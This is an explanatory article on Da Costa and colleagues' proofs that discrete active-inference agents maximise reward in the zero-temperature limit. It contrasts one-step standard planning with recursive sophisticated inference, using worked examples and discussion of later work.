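# When Discrete Active Inference Maximises Reward: The Bellman-Optimality Results of Da Costa and Colleagues

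## The question, and the two accounts of good action it compares

Active inference is a theory of perception and behaviour from neuroscience. An active-inference agent has a model of its surroundings, uses it to predict what will follow from each course of action, and picks the course whose predicted future is closest to the one it prefers. In reinforcement learning, the environment gives the agent a numerical reward, and a good agent collects as much of it as it can in the long run. Lancelot Da Costa, Noor Sajid, Thomas Parr, Karl Friston and Ryan Smith asked how and when active-inference agents take the actions that maximise reward, and answered with proofs for a restricted class of problems. If the agent's preferences favour reward above everything else, the standard form of active inference is guaranteed to maximise reward only when it plans a single step ahead, while a newer, recursive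 form does so over any finite number of steps.

The paper has had two titles. *The relationship between dynamic programming and active inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) presented dynamic programming, the classical family of methods for maximising cumulative reward, as a limiting case of active inference. The preprint, dated September 2020, is now listed as *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020). The authors kept revising it until 2022, and *Neural Computation* published it in March 2023 as *Reward Maximization Through Discrete Active Inference* (2023). The text under the older title already contained both theorems about planning horizons, but its abstract did not mention horizons, so someone who read only the abstract could have concluded that any active-inference agent becomes a reward maximiser in the limit. The published abstract states the one-step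 restriction explicitly. The authors also moved the proofs to an appendix and expanded a short note on reward learning into a wider comparison with reinforcement learning.

*What is value*, a paper from 2012, had already connected the two fields. It argued that free-energy minimisation and optimal decision theory give the same solutions once prior beliefs about transitions between states replace decision theory's policies. By 2020, researchers had begun to run both kinds of agent on the same tasks, which gave them a practical reason to want a more precise answer. Sajid and co-authors found that the two performed similarly in FrozenLake, a small simulated environment, while it stayed fixed, and that active inference performed better when it changed. Performance scores like these don't show whether the two agents pursue the same goal.

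### Good action as maximal reward

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of choice over time in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent sees the state. Da Costa and colleagues work with the finite-horizon kind, which consists of:

- a finite set of states and a finite set of actions;
- time steps 0, 1, …, T, where T is the planning horizon;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
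- the probability of starting in each state;
- a reward R(s), a finite number that the agent receives for being in state s.

Making reward depend only on the state loses no generality. If the reward in some problem also depends on the previous state and action, one can include them in the description of the current state. The setup also omits discounting, the usual practice of giving later rewards less weight. Discounting keeps an infinite sum finite, so it is unnecessary for a sum of T terms.

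A state-action policy, written Π, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every state and time. The value function scores it by the reward still to come:

v(s, t) = E[R(sₜ₊₁) + R(sₜ₊₂) + … + R(s_T)], starting from state s at time t and following Π.

The sum begins at t + 1 because the agent's current action cannot change the reward for its current state. A policy is Bellman-optimal (after Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming) if its value is at least as high as any other policy's from every state at every time. This includes states that a good agent would never enter, so an agent that acts perfectly from the start but would act badly if something moved it into one of those states does not have a Bellman-optimal policy.

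At least one Bellman-optimal policy always exists, and often there are several. Da Costa and colleagues prove existence with Zorn's lemma, which is used to show that an ordered collection has a member that no other exceeds. This falls slightly short of proving that an optimal policy exists, because their ordering of policies is partial, so a policy that no other exceeds need not be at least as good as every other. The result still holds, since backward induction constructs an optimal policy.

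Backward induction solves the last decision first. At time T − 1 only one reward remains, so for each state the agent finds the action with the highest expected R(s_T) and records the value it achieves. At T − 2 it does the same, except that each possible next state now counts for its own reward plus the value just recorded there. It continues in this way back to time 0. In symbols, writing V for the best achievable value and setting V(s, T) = 0:

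V(s, t) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + V(s′, t + 1)], summing over next states s′.

This is the Bellman equation. As a small invented example, let T = 2, with two actions, left and right. From the start, left leads to a room L with reward 0, and right leads to a room M with reward 1. From L, left leads to a final state with reward 4 with probability 0.75 and otherwise to one with reward 0, while right always leads to the latter. From M, both actions lead to a final state with reward 1.

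The agent begins with the second decision. In L, left has an expected reward of 0.75 × 4 = 3 and right has 0, so it records left as the best action, with a value of 3. In M, both actions have an expected reward of 1. It then turns to the first decision, where left gives a total of 0 + 3 = 3 and right gives 1 + 1 = 2, so it goes left even though right has the higher immediate reward.

Da Costa and colleagues justify the algorithm in two steps. They first show (Proposition 10) that a policy is Bellman-optimal exactly when it is optimal from time 1 onwards and its first action maximises expected reward given that continuation. If a policy sometimes took an inferior first action, moving that probability to a better action would raise its value, so the policy would not be optimal. Conversely, if the continuation cannot be improved and the first action is the best available with that continuation,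 no other policy can do better. Proposition 11 applies this argument at each time step in turn, which gives the whole algorithm. They write there that an optimal policy gives an action positive probability "if and only if" the action attains the maximum. Where actions tie, this should read "only if", since a policy that always goes left from M is as good as one that mixes.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used backward induction in 1913 to prove that chess has optimal strategies. A solution needs an entry for every state at every time, which is far too many in chess and in most real problems. This does not affect the theorems, because they use backward induction as a standard of correctness, regardless of how much computation it would take.

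### Good action as reaching a preferred future

An active-inference agent has a generative model, a probabilistic account of how the world's states change and produce the agent's observations. It first uses the model to perceive, which in this theory means inferring a probability distribution over the states that might have produced its observations. Calculating this distribution exactly is usually intractable, so the agent searches a family of simpler distributions for the one that minimises variational free energy, which is the member of the family closest to the exact distribution.

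In an MDP there is little left to perceive. The agent sees its present state and remembers the earlier ones, so only the future remains to infer, and the agent knows the transition probabilities. For any action sequence, meaning a fixed list of future actions, it can multiply those probabilities together to get Q, its predictive distribution over future states. Q is then exactly right. (Active-inference researchers usually call an action sequence a "policy", which invites confusion with the state-action policies above. Da Costa and colleagues avoid the word in that sense, and Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, a review of how active inference relates to other theories of decision, use "plan".)

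To choose among action sequences, the agent needs a statement of what it wants. This is the preference distribution C, which assigns a probability to each possible future. The agent then minimises its expected free energy, G. For an MDP:

G(action sequence) = KL[Q(future states | action sequence) ‖ C(future states)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over possible futures, of the logarithm of the ratio of predicted to preferred probability, weighted by the predicted probabilities. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. The divergence is infinite if the agent predicts, with any positive probability, a future to which C assigns none, but failing to predict a future that C allows does not make it infinite.

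The theory assumes that agents minimise G. Sweeney and colleagues call this a modelling postulate and compare it to the assumption in Bayesian decision theory that agents maximise expected utility.

Da Costa and colleagues split G into two parts:

G = expected surprise − entropy of future states

The surprise of a future is −log C, a number that is large when the future is improbable under the agent's preferences. (It has nothing to do with feeling surprised.) Entropy measures how widely the predictions spread over different futures. Minimising G therefore means heading for preferred states while keeping the range of possible futures broad, and the two aims can conflict. Suppose that there are two states, A and B, that C gives them probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and that the agent has one step and three actions:

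| Probability that the action leads to A | Expected surprise | Entropy | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.916 | 0.693 | 0.223 |

If the reward is in A, a reward maximiser takes the first action. The active-inference agent takes the second, because that action reproduces the preferred 80:20 split exactly. The agent is also indifferent between certainty of A and a 50:50 split. So an agent can prefer the rewarding state and still pass up a sure way of reaching it. The theorems therefore concern a limit in which preferences become ever sharper.

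Many problems hide the state. In a partially observed MDP (POMDP) the agent sees only observations that carry incomplete information about the state, and G gains a term:

G = KL[Q(states) ‖ C(states)] + expected entropy of observations given states

The first term is now called risk and the second ambiguity. A thermometer whose readings scatter widely at any one temperature has high ambiguity. If an action leads to states where the observation is a coin flip, ambiguity adds 0.693 to G, about three times the 0.223 that separates the best action in the table from the other two. An agent with moderate preferences may therefore give up some reward to reach states where its observations are less ambiguous.

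An observation can be unambiguous but uninformative. For example, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees has no ambiguity, but its reading gives no information about the temperature. Sweeney and colleagues account for this by regrouping the terms. They define preferences over observations, whereas Da Costa and colleagues define them over states. In Sweeney and colleagues' version, the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity equals the information the agent expects to gain about the hidden state, which is zero for the stuck thermometer. Da Costa and colleagues treat the two versions of risk as equal when the agent infers states accurately.

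### What the proofs assume

All the theorems assume finite sets of states and actions and a finite horizon. They also assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities, the reward function and, in a POMDP, the observation probabilities. This removes much of the difficulty of reinforcement learning, where algorithms typically have to learn from experience how the world works or where the reward is. The remaining problem is closer to a control problem, in which an agent with a correct model has to decide what to do.

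The agent must also infer exactly, which it does automatically in an MDP. This is a strong demand in a POMDP, because the simpler distributions that make inference tractable may not include the right answer. Da Costa and colleagues concede that, when the right answer is excluded, how far the reward result holds depends entirely on how good the approximation is. The theorems also concern the exact value of G, but calculating it for every action sequence takes a lot of computation, so modellers often treat successive future states as independent or abandon unpromising sequences early.

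The proofs do not cover learning. Da Costa and colleagues discuss it in an appendix, where the agent treats reward as one more observation and counts how often it occurs in each state. The agent holds a probability distribution over the possible reward probabilities, which narrows as the counts grow. They do not guarantee that it will converge on the true reward probabilities. An agent that misjudges which state it was in adds the count to the wrong state, an error they liken to "jumping to conclusions too quickly".

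## How a reward is turned into a preference

A reward function gives each state a number, but an active-inference agent needs a probability for each state. Da Costa and colleagues convert one into the other with an exponential:

C_β(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Z(β), where Z(β) is the sum of exp(βR(s′)) over all states s′.

Dividing by Z(β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The inverse temperature β, a positive number, sets how sharply preferences favour high-reward states. Its name comes from statistical mechanics, where the same formula, with energy in place of −R, gives the probability that a physical system is in a given state. If one state's reward is 1 higher than another's, C_β makes it exp(β) times as probable, which is about 2.7 times when β = 1 and about 22,000 times when β = 10. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the preferences unchanged. Doubling every reward has the same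 effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little unless the scale of the rewards is known.

In the earlier example, states A and B had preferred probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The formula gives these probabilities if A has reward 1, B has reward 0 and β = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. With those preferences, the agent did not take a sure route to A. It takes that route if β rises above about 2.5.

Planning over several steps calls for preferences over trajectories, meaning whole sequences of future states. Since rewards add up over time and exponentials of sums multiply, the extension is simple:

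C_β(s₁, …, sₙ) = C_β(s₁) × … × C_β(sₙ),

where n is the number of steps left. This distribution covers every sequence of states that one could write down, including sequences that the environment makes impossible, and that will matter when β goes to infinity.

The surprise of a trajectory, −log C_β, is now −β times its total reward, plus n log Z(β). Putting this into the formula for expected free energy (expected surprise minus the entropy of future states) gives

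G = −β × expected reward − entropy of future states + n log Z(β).

The last term is the same for every action sequence, so it cannot affect the choice. Minimising G is therefore the same as maximising

β × expected reward + entropy of future states.

Dividing by β turns this into expected reward plus entropy/β, the form in which Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, writes the one-step objective. So 1/β is the amount of expected reward that the agent will give up for one more nat of entropy. (A nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms, and a fair coin flip has 0.693 of them.)

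The theory does not set the rate at which active inference exchanges information for reward, a gap that Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) also criticise in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*. A fixed rate can fail badly when agents have to learn the transition probabilities, a case that Da Costa and colleagues' theorems exclude. After N tries of an action, the information that the agent expects from another try shrinks like 1/N, while the amount by which it may be underestimating the action's value shrinks only like 1/√N. The incentive to explore therefore fades too soon, and on some problems the agent has a fixed chance of abandoning the best action.

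### Lemma 14

When the transition probabilities are known, every action sequence that minimises G also maximises expected reward in the zero-temperature limit, as β grows without bound (Lemma 14). If several sequences tie for the highest expected reward, the minimisers of G are those with the greatest entropy of future states.

Da Costa and colleagues' proof rewrites G as above and then observes that for very large β a minimiser must first of all maximise expected reward. The missing detail is easy to supply. Take a sequence a with the highest expected reward and a sequence b that falls short of it by some amount d > 0. The agent prefers a to b whenever

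βd > entropy under b − entropy under a.

The right-hand side does not depend on β, because the agent's predictions come from the transition probabilities alone. The inequality therefore holds once β is large enough. There are only finitely many action sequences, so some finite β is large enough for all such comparisons. Above that value, only reward-maximising sequences can minimise G. These sequences have equal reward terms, so their values of G differ only in the entropy term.

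This argument requires a finite set of actions. If the agent in the two-state example could choose any probability p of reaching A, it would choose p = exp(β)/(1 + exp(β)), which approaches 1 as β grows but never reaches it. With finitely many actions, the set of minimisers stops changing at some finite β, so the agent reaches the limit in the lemma.

Da Costa and colleagues describe the tie-break as keeping options open, in the sense of committing least to a particular sequence of states. The phrase can mislead because a high-entropy future need not offer the agent more choices. Once the action sequence is fixed, all the variety in the agent's future comes from chance in the environment.

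Da Costa and colleagues illustrate the limit with a line of states on which the agent's predictions form a bell curve of fixed width, and only the curve's centre depends on the action. As β grows, the preferences concentrate on the best state, and the agent centres its predictions there. This is an easy case for the lemma because a curve of fixed width has essentially the same entropy wherever it is centred, so the agent never has to trade reward against entropy.

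### How large β has to be

A one-step example shows the competition. Neither it nor the bound that follows appears in the paper, but both follow from its definitions. Action A leads for certain to a state with reward 1. Action B leads to one of four other states, each with probability 0.25 and reward 0.9. The starting state has reward 0. The quantity to maximise is β for A and 0.9β + ln 4 for B, so B wins whenever

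β < ln 4 / 0.1 ≈ 13.9.

| β | Preferred probability of the reward-1 state | Preferred probability of each 0.9 state | G for A | G for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.405 | 0.149 | 0.905 | 0.519 | B |
| 20 | 0.649 | 0.088 | 0.433 | 1.046 | A |
| 50 | 0.974 | 0.007 | 0.027 | 3.640 | A |

At β = 10, the state with reward 1 is by far the most preferred, but the other four together have about 60% of the probability in the preference distribution. Spreading over those four therefore matches the preferences better than reaching the best state with certainty. The agent gives up a tenth of the available reward even though its model and calculations are correct.

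How large must β be in general? Write |S| for the number of states. The entropy of n future states is at least 0 and at most n ln|S|, so no sequence can have an entropy advantage of more than n ln|S| over another. If the best action sequences beat all others by at least Δ in expected reward, then

β > n ln|S| / Δ

is enough to guarantee that the agent picks one of the best. In the example there are six states, counting the start, and the condition asks for β > ln 6 / 0.1 ≈ 17.9. The true threshold is 13.9, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It can also be very demanding. With 100 states, ten steps and a gap of 0.01, it asks for a β of about 4,600.

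By the same reasoning, even an agent with a smaller β picks a sequence whose expected reward is within n ln|S| / β of the best. This bound holds for every β and doesn't require a gap between the best sequence and the rest, so it is probably the more useful guarantee when several sequences are nearly equally good.

If the outcome of every action is certain, each action sequence leads to exactly one trajectory and so has zero entropy. The agent then maximises reward for any positive β.

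The lemma's main claim also holds under the common shortcut of treating successive future states as independent. Expected total reward depends only on the probabilities of the states at each time, so if those are right, the reward term is unchanged. The entropy term becomes the sum of the entropies at each time, which is still at most n ln|S|, so both bounds still hold. Only the tie-break can change, because the shortcut overstates the entropy of some plans, such as one in which an early coin flip determines every later state.

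### Why the limit applies to the choice

In their lemma and theorems, Da Costa and colleagues find the minimisers for each β and then let β grow. Only this order works in general. The alternative is to take the limit first, by giving the agent infinitely sharp preferences and then working out what it does. Da Costa and colleagues described the result this way in the 2020 version of their paper, where they wrote that active inference reduces to dynamic programming when the target distribution puts all its probability on reward-maximising trajectories.

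In the limit of large β, C_β gives equal probability to all trajectories that stay in top-reward states at every step, and zero probability to all others. This does not depend on whether the agent can follow the preferred trajectories. Any action sequence that might lead even briefly to a lower-reward state therefore has infinite G.

In the two-step example from the previous section, the top reward is 4, which is available only in a final state. Every first action leads to room L or room M, with rewards 0 and 1, so under the limiting preferences all four action sequences have infinite G and the agent cannot rank them.

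For large β, by contrast, G is approximately

β × (n × top reward − expected reward) − entropy + n ln k,

where k is the number of top-reward states. The bracket is how far the plan is expected to fall short of earning the top reward at every step. In the example, n × top reward is 2 × 4 = 8. At β = 10 this gives:

| Action sequence | Expected reward | Entropy | G at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 3 | 0.562 | 49.4 |
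| Right, then either | 2 | 0 | 60 |
| Left, right | 0 | 0 | 80 |

All these values go to infinity as β does, but at different rates. Going left twice is the best choice at every β, so it is also the choice in the limit.

A third option is to divide G by β before letting β grow. This leaves only the expected shortfall, which is finite and ranks the plans correctly by reward. The tie-break is lost because the entropy term vanishes when divided by β. Wei means this version when describing infinite β as purely optimising reward.

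### When the state is hidden

In a POMDP, where G also includes ambiguity, the agent maximises

β × expected reward + entropy of future states − ambiguity.

Proposition 18 extends Lemma 14 to this case. If the agent infers hidden states exactly, then in the zero-temperature limit every action sequence that minimises G also maximises expected reward, given the observations so far. The proof is nearly the same because ambiguity, like entropy, does not grow with β. With |O| possible observations, ambiguity is at most n ln|O|, so β > n(ln|S| + ln|O|) / Δ is now sufficient.

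When sequences tie, the tie-break selects those with the largest value of entropy minus ambiguity. Da Costa and colleagues describe the selected sequences as maximising entropy and minimising ambiguity, but there may be no sequence that does both, in which case the choice depends on the difference between the two. They also call the resulting observations maximally informative. The tie-break favours clear observations over noisy ones, but low ambiguity alone does not make an observation informative, as in the earlier example of the thermometer stuck at 20 degrees.

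So in the limit the agent will accept more ambiguity for any gain in expected reward, however small. This may not be the best way to earn reward when states are hidden. An agent that scores fixed action sequences ignores how it could use later observations, so it tends to undervalue them. Wei studied whether an explicit reward for information can compensate, using an infinite horizon with discounting and preferences over observations. With this added reward, the upper bound on the agent's shortfall from the best possible policy is lower than for an agent that plans the same way on reward alone. This doesn't show that the first agent earns more, because it compares only worst-case bounds, and it assumes that every action the agents take yields at least 2 nats of expected information. But it gives a reason to doubt that a higher β is always better. Wei also warns that if β is too low, the agent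 may pursue information at the expense of reward, and suggests setting rewards far enough apart that the agent's gain in reward outweighs its loss in information.

Approximate inference causes a problem that no choice of β can solve. The agent maximises expected reward under its own predictions, and if those are wrong, β scales an incorrect expected reward. Suppose opening a box gives reward 1 if the box is full and 0 otherwise, while leaving it shut gives a certain 0.5. Exact inference from the agent's observations would give a probability of 0.4 that the box is full, but the agent's approximation gives 0.6. For large β the agent opens the box because it expects 0.6, but the correct expectation is 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 it would get by leaving the box shut.

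If the error in the agent's probabilities is bounded, so is the reward it loses. Suppose that for every action sequence, the agent's probability for any set of futures is within ε of the correct one, and that total reward differs by at most W between the best and worst futures. Each expected reward is then off by at most εW, so in the limit the agent's choice has an expected reward at most 2εW below the best available. In the box example, ε is 0.2 and W is 1, so the loss could be up to 0.4, and it is actually 0.1. Proposition 18 does not include this bound.

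## Why the number of steps planned ahead matters

Lemma 14 ranks whole action sequences, but an agent takes one action at a time and sees a new state after each. It therefore needs a rule for choosing its next action, and that rule must include an assumption about the actions that will follow.

### The standard scheme

At each step, an agent using the standard scheme

1. calculates G for every action sequence up to the planning horizon;
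2. gives each sequence the weight exp(−G);
3. adds up, for each possible first action, the weights of all the sequences that begin with it;
4. takes the action with the largest total.

It then observes the new state and plans again from there.

By Theorem 15 in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, the standard scheme is Bellman-optimal for a horizon of 1 in MDPs with known transition probabilities, in the zero-temperature limit. With one decision left, every sequence is a single action, so each action's total has only one term, and the action with the lowest G has the largest total. By Lemma 14, that action maximises expected reward.

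In the theorem, the horizon is both the length of the problem and the number of steps the agent plans ahead. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent looking one step ahead will do well in a longer problem. In the earlier example with rooms L and M, such an agent goes right and gets a lower total reward than it could have.

Da Costa and colleagues argue that the standard scheme does not maximise reward over longer horizons because it differs from backward induction. But two different calculations can lead to the same action, and the paper gives no example in which these two lead to different actions, so a small one follows.

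### An example with two steps

In the starting state, "safe" leads to room M, where both actions lead to a final state with reward 0.6. "Risky" leads to room X or room Y, each with probability 0.5. In X, "left" leads to a final state with reward 1 and "right" to one with reward 0. In Y, these rewards are swapped. No other state has any reward.

The Bellman-optimal policy is to take the risky action, look at which room it led to, and then go left in X or right in Y. This earns 1 for certain. A fixed sequence cannot do this, because it has to commit to left or right in advance:

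| Action sequence | Expected reward | Entropy | Weight, leaving out a common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, left | 0.6 | 0 | exp(0.6β) |
| Safe, right | 0.6 | 0 | exp(0.6β) |
| Risky, left | 0.5 | ln 2 | 2 exp(0.5β) |
| Risky, right | 0.5 | ln 2 | 2 exp(0.5β) |

The totals are 2 exp(0.6β) for safe and 4 exp(0.5β) for risky. Safe has the larger total when exp(0.1β) exceeds 2, or when β is above 10 ln 2 ≈ 6.9. At β = 10 the totals are about 807 and 594, and at β = 20 they are about 326,000 and 88,000. The agent therefore chooses safe and loses 0.4 of reward, and raising β further strengthens its preference for this wrong choice.

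When β is below 6.9, the agent takes the risky action, but only because that action could lead to either of two rooms, which adds entropy. Once it is in X or Y, it plans again with one step left and picks the action that earns 1. So raising β from 5 to 10 lowers this agent's reward from 1 to 0.6.

The agent's mistake is to plan open-loop, which means planning a fixed sequence of actions. Closed-loop planning lets later actions depend on what happens. The standard agent does observe each new state and replan, but it doesn't account for this replanning when it evaluates the risky action.

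Da Costa and colleagues explain the shortfall differently, pointing out that the scheme sums weights over all future courses of action, including ones the agent would reject after seeing the next state. In this example, however, the summing does no harm. Each first action begins two sequences with the same G, so an agent that simply followed a sequence with the lowest G would make the same choice at every β. More generally, as β grows, the sequences with the highest expected reward come to dominate the totals, but the planning is still open-loop.

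Adding up the weights of action sequences that share a first action causes a separate distortion at finite β. Suppose there are ten actions and every outcome is certain. One first action leads to a room where one action gives a reward of 1 and the other nine give nothing. Another leads to a room where all ten give 0.9. The totals are exp(β) + 9 for the first room and 10 exp(0.9β) for the second, so the second room has the larger total until β reaches about 23. The sequence with the reward of 1 has the lowest G, but the ten slightly worse sequences together outweigh it.

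This raises the β that is enough to guarantee a good choice. With n steps left, |S| states, |A| actions and a gap of Δ in expected reward between the best fixed sequences and all others, the condition

β > (n ln|S| + (n − 1) ln|A|) / Δ

ensures that the agent's action begins one of the best sequences. The second term in the bracket is the price of adding up.

The standard scheme is also optimal in the limit at any finite horizon for a large class of problems. If every outcome is certain, the agent can predict which state it will be in at each step, so a fixed sequence of actions can achieve everything that a state-action policy can. The last action may have uncertain outcomes, since no decision comes after it. This is why the standard scheme is optimal in the example with rooms L and M at a horizon of 2. These results do not appear in the paper, but they follow from its definitions. The abstract's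 statement that the scheme can be optimal for horizons of 1 "but not beyond" must therefore mean only that there is no general guarantee beyond 1.

### The recursive scheme

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, introduced a form of active inference that plans closed-loop. They took the word "sophisticated" from economics, where it describes an agent with beliefs about its own or other agents' beliefs. In an MDP, the scheme scores a single action in a given state. For the last decision,

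G(a | s, T − 1) = KL[Q(s′ | s, a) ‖ C(s′)],

and for every earlier one,

G(a | s, t) = KL[Q(s′ | s, a) ‖ C(s′)] + the average, over next states s′, of the lowest G available in s′ at t + 1.

In the two-step example, the agent first works out that it would go left in X and right in Y. Each of these choices has G = ln Z − β, where Z is the normalising constant of the preference distribution. Adding the first step gives

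- G(risky) = 2 ln Z − β − ln 2
- G(safe) = 2 ln Z − 0.6β

Risky has the lower value by 0.4β + ln 2, so the recursive agent chooses it at every positive β.

Theorem 16 extends this result to any finite horizon, showing that the recursive scheme is Bellman-optimal in the zero-temperature limit for an MDP with known transition probabilities. Da Costa and colleagues prove it by induction on the horizon, with Theorem 15 as the base case for a horizon of 1. If the result holds for T − 1 steps, the agent's decisions from time 1 onwards are optimal, and by Proposition 10 it only remains to show that the first action maximises expected reward given those later decisions. Expanding the recursion shows that G for the first action is the expected divergence over the whole future, provided the agent continues as planned. The argument behind Lemma 14 then applies again.

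The connection with backward induction is easier to see if one writes the divergence as reward and entropy. Let W(s, t) be the negative of the lowest G, divided by β and without the constant terms. Then W(s, T) = 0 and

W(s, t) = max over a of { Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + W(s′, t + 1)] + entropy of s′ / β }.

This is the Bellman equation with a bonus for uncertain outcomes, and the bonus disappears as β grows. The bonuses add up to at most n ln|S| / β, so at finite β the recursive agent's expected reward is within that amount of the Bellman-optimal value, a guarantee the paper does not include. The previous section gave the same formula for the sequence with the lowest G, but compared it only with the best fixed sequence. In the two-step example, the best fixed sequence earns 0.6 and the Bellman-optimal policy earns 1.

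In the theorem, the recursive scheme "coincides with" backward induction in the sense that it yields one of the solutions backward induction allows. When several actions earn the same reward, the scheme keeps those with the greatest entropy of future states.

Friston and colleagues use a slightly different rule for later actions. Their agent expects to take each action with a probability proportional to exp(−G), whereas the agent in Theorem 16 expects to take only actions with the lowest G. The difference fades as β goes to infinity, because the probability of an inferior action shrinks exponentially while the gap between its G and the lowest G grows only in proportion to β.

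### When the state is hidden

Da Costa and colleagues extend both results to POMDPs without stating a separate theorem. They write that if the agent infers states exactly, the standard scheme maximises reward over one step and the recursive scheme does so over any finite horizon. The extension is sound if the agent's beliefs replace states. The same induction then works because, with finitely many actions and observations, the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs within a finite horizon, and both entropy and ambiguity stay bounded as β grows.

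Hidden states put open-loop planning at a greater disadvantage, because observations are then informative even when every action has a certain effect. Friston and colleagues describe a game with three arms. One of the outer arms raises the player's winnings and the other lowers them, but the player does not know which is which and cannot switch after choosing. The middle arm pays nothing but reveals the good arm. A player who compares fixed sequences of actions by expected payoff alone finds them all equal, while a player who plans closed-loop sees that pulling the middle arm first leads to a certain win.

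Wei generalises the comparison. Under the standard objective, planning is open-loop, meaning that the agent predicts its future beliefs by applying the transition probabilities repeatedly, as though no further observations would arrive. From any belief, planning with observations has at least as high a value as open-loop planning. The advantage from one observation is at most R_max √(2I) / (1 − γ), where R_max is the largest absolute reward, γ is the discount factor and I is the information that the observation is expected to provide, in nats. If observations provide no information, open-loop planning loses no value.

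The standard objective also rewards information, which gives the agent a reason to pull the middle arm even though it ignores what it could do with the answer. The worst-case bounds mentioned in the previous section come from Wei's Theorem 5.5. For an open-loop agent that plans on reward alone, the bound is

ε / (1 − γ) + (C + 1) γ R_max I* / (1 − γ)²,

where ε measures how far the agent's choices differ in value from the best policy's, C limits how differently the two policies distribute their visits, and I* is the average information gain under the best policy. Rewarding information lowers the bound by (C + 1) I* / (1 − γ).

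The assumptions are strong. One is that the agent with the information reward has an ε no larger than the other agent's, which is part of what one would hope to prove. Another is that every action provides at least 2 nats of expected information. A yes-or-no observation can provide at most 0.693 nats, so to reach 2 nats the agent would need at least eight possible observations, and they would have to remain informative forever.

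Under these assumptions the bounds are also too loose to be useful. C is at least 1 and I* at least 2, so with γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is at least 360 without the information reward and at least 320 with it. Total discounted reward here always lies between −10 and 10, so no policy can fall more than 20 short of the optimum. The theorem therefore cannot be used to estimate how much reward an agent gains by valuing information.

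Two papers from 2026 add related results, but neither tightens this bound. Kandemir and Çelikok show that when an agent has to learn the transition probabilities, its loss can grow in proportion to the number of episodes, and that calibrating the information reward reduces this loss to the order of the square root of the number of steps.

*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) examines planning methods that infer actions and future states together. Without a correction, such a method can assume lucky outcomes that no policy could bring about. This is the opposite of the error in the two-step example, where the agent underestimates how well it will respond to chance. The paper shows that putting expected free energy into the objective does not remove the excessive optimism, and that planning over policies needs a separate correction.

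In their simulations, this correction alone raised success only from 51.9% to 54.5% in a version of FrozenLake, where the confidence intervals overlap, and from 1.2% to 5.5% in Wumpus World, a grid with hidden hazards. Adding all the expected-free-energy terms raised success to 95.9% in FrozenLake and 40.7% in Wumpus World, so most of the improvement in these environments came from valuing information.

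### What deep planning costs

Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference*, compare the cost of planning T steps ahead:

| Method | Evaluations | With 100 states, 8 actions and 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scheme | \|S\| × \|A\|^T | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Recursive scheme, full tree search | (\|S\| × \|A\|)^T | 3.5 × 10⁴³ |
| Dynamic programming | \|S\| × \|A\| × T | 12,000 |

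(For another case, with four actions and 30 steps, they print 10¹⁸ for the standard scheme and 10⁶⁸ for the recursive one. Their formulas give about 10²⁰ and 10⁷⁸.)

The middle figure is enormous because a forward tree search evaluates the same state again each time a different path leads to it. This repetition is unnecessary in an MDP, because the recursion in Theorem 16 can start from the last step and store one value for each state, action and time, as the dynamic-programming variant does. Each evaluation still involves a sum over next states, so the third figure could rise to about 1.2 million if it counted elementary operations, which is still very little computation.

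The saving is harder to justify when states are hidden. An exact plan depends on the agent's belief, and many histories lead to different beliefs. Paul and colleagues instead store values by observation, so two histories that end in the same observation lead to the same plan. The optimality result for POMDPs does not cover this approximation.

Friston and colleagues keep the forward search but abandon a branch when the probability of an action or outcome falls below 1/16. This greatly reduces the search, but it conflicts with the limit in the theorem. The agent must judge a branch before searching it. If it uses the immediate G alone, it drops one of two actions whenever that action's G is more than ln 15 ≈ 2.7 higher than the other's. In the example with rooms L and M, going left gives 1 less immediate reward, so for any β above 2.7 the agent would drop that action and never find that it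 leads to a higher total. As preferences become sharper, a smaller loss of immediate reward is enough for the agent to drop an action.

### What the simulations found

Friston and colleagues first simulated a rat in a T-shaped maze. Either the left or the right arm held a reward, the other held a foot-shock, and the bottom arm held a cue that was correct 95% of the time. The rat had 32 trials of two moves each, and after the first few trials the reward was always on the left. A rat that planned two moves ahead visited the cue until trial 16 and then went straight to the reward. A rat that planned one move ahead switched earlier, at trial 10. But when the researchers made the cue's location slightly unpleasant, the rat that planned one move ahead stayed at the start and never collected any reward. The rat that planned two moves ahead still used the cue, and switched at trial 12.

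In a second maze, an 8 × 8 grid, the rat knew where the shocks were and preferred to be near the centre. With a horizon of one or three moves, it got stuck behind a barrier close to the target. With a horizon of four, it took the shortest route, even where this meant temporarily moving away from the centre. When the rat had to learn where the shocks were, it could follow the shortest path after four attempts of eight moves each.

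These results show that looking further ahead helps, but they do not test the difference between Theorems 15 and 16. The "unsophisticated" rat in the first maze looks only one move ahead, so it is not a standard agent with a longer horizon. In the second maze, the rat knows the layout, so it has little to react to. If its moves always succeed, a standard agent with a horizon of four and a large enough β should find the same route.

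Paul and colleagues tested the dynamic-programming variant in grid worlds of up to 900 states, 497 of which the agent could enter. In the harder versions, 25% noise affected movement and observation. The agent planned 80 steps ahead and had to learn how the world worked. It performed about as well as Dyna-Q, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that also learns a model, and better when the goal moved every ten episodes. It was slower than an agent moving at random in the first episodes because it spent them exploring.

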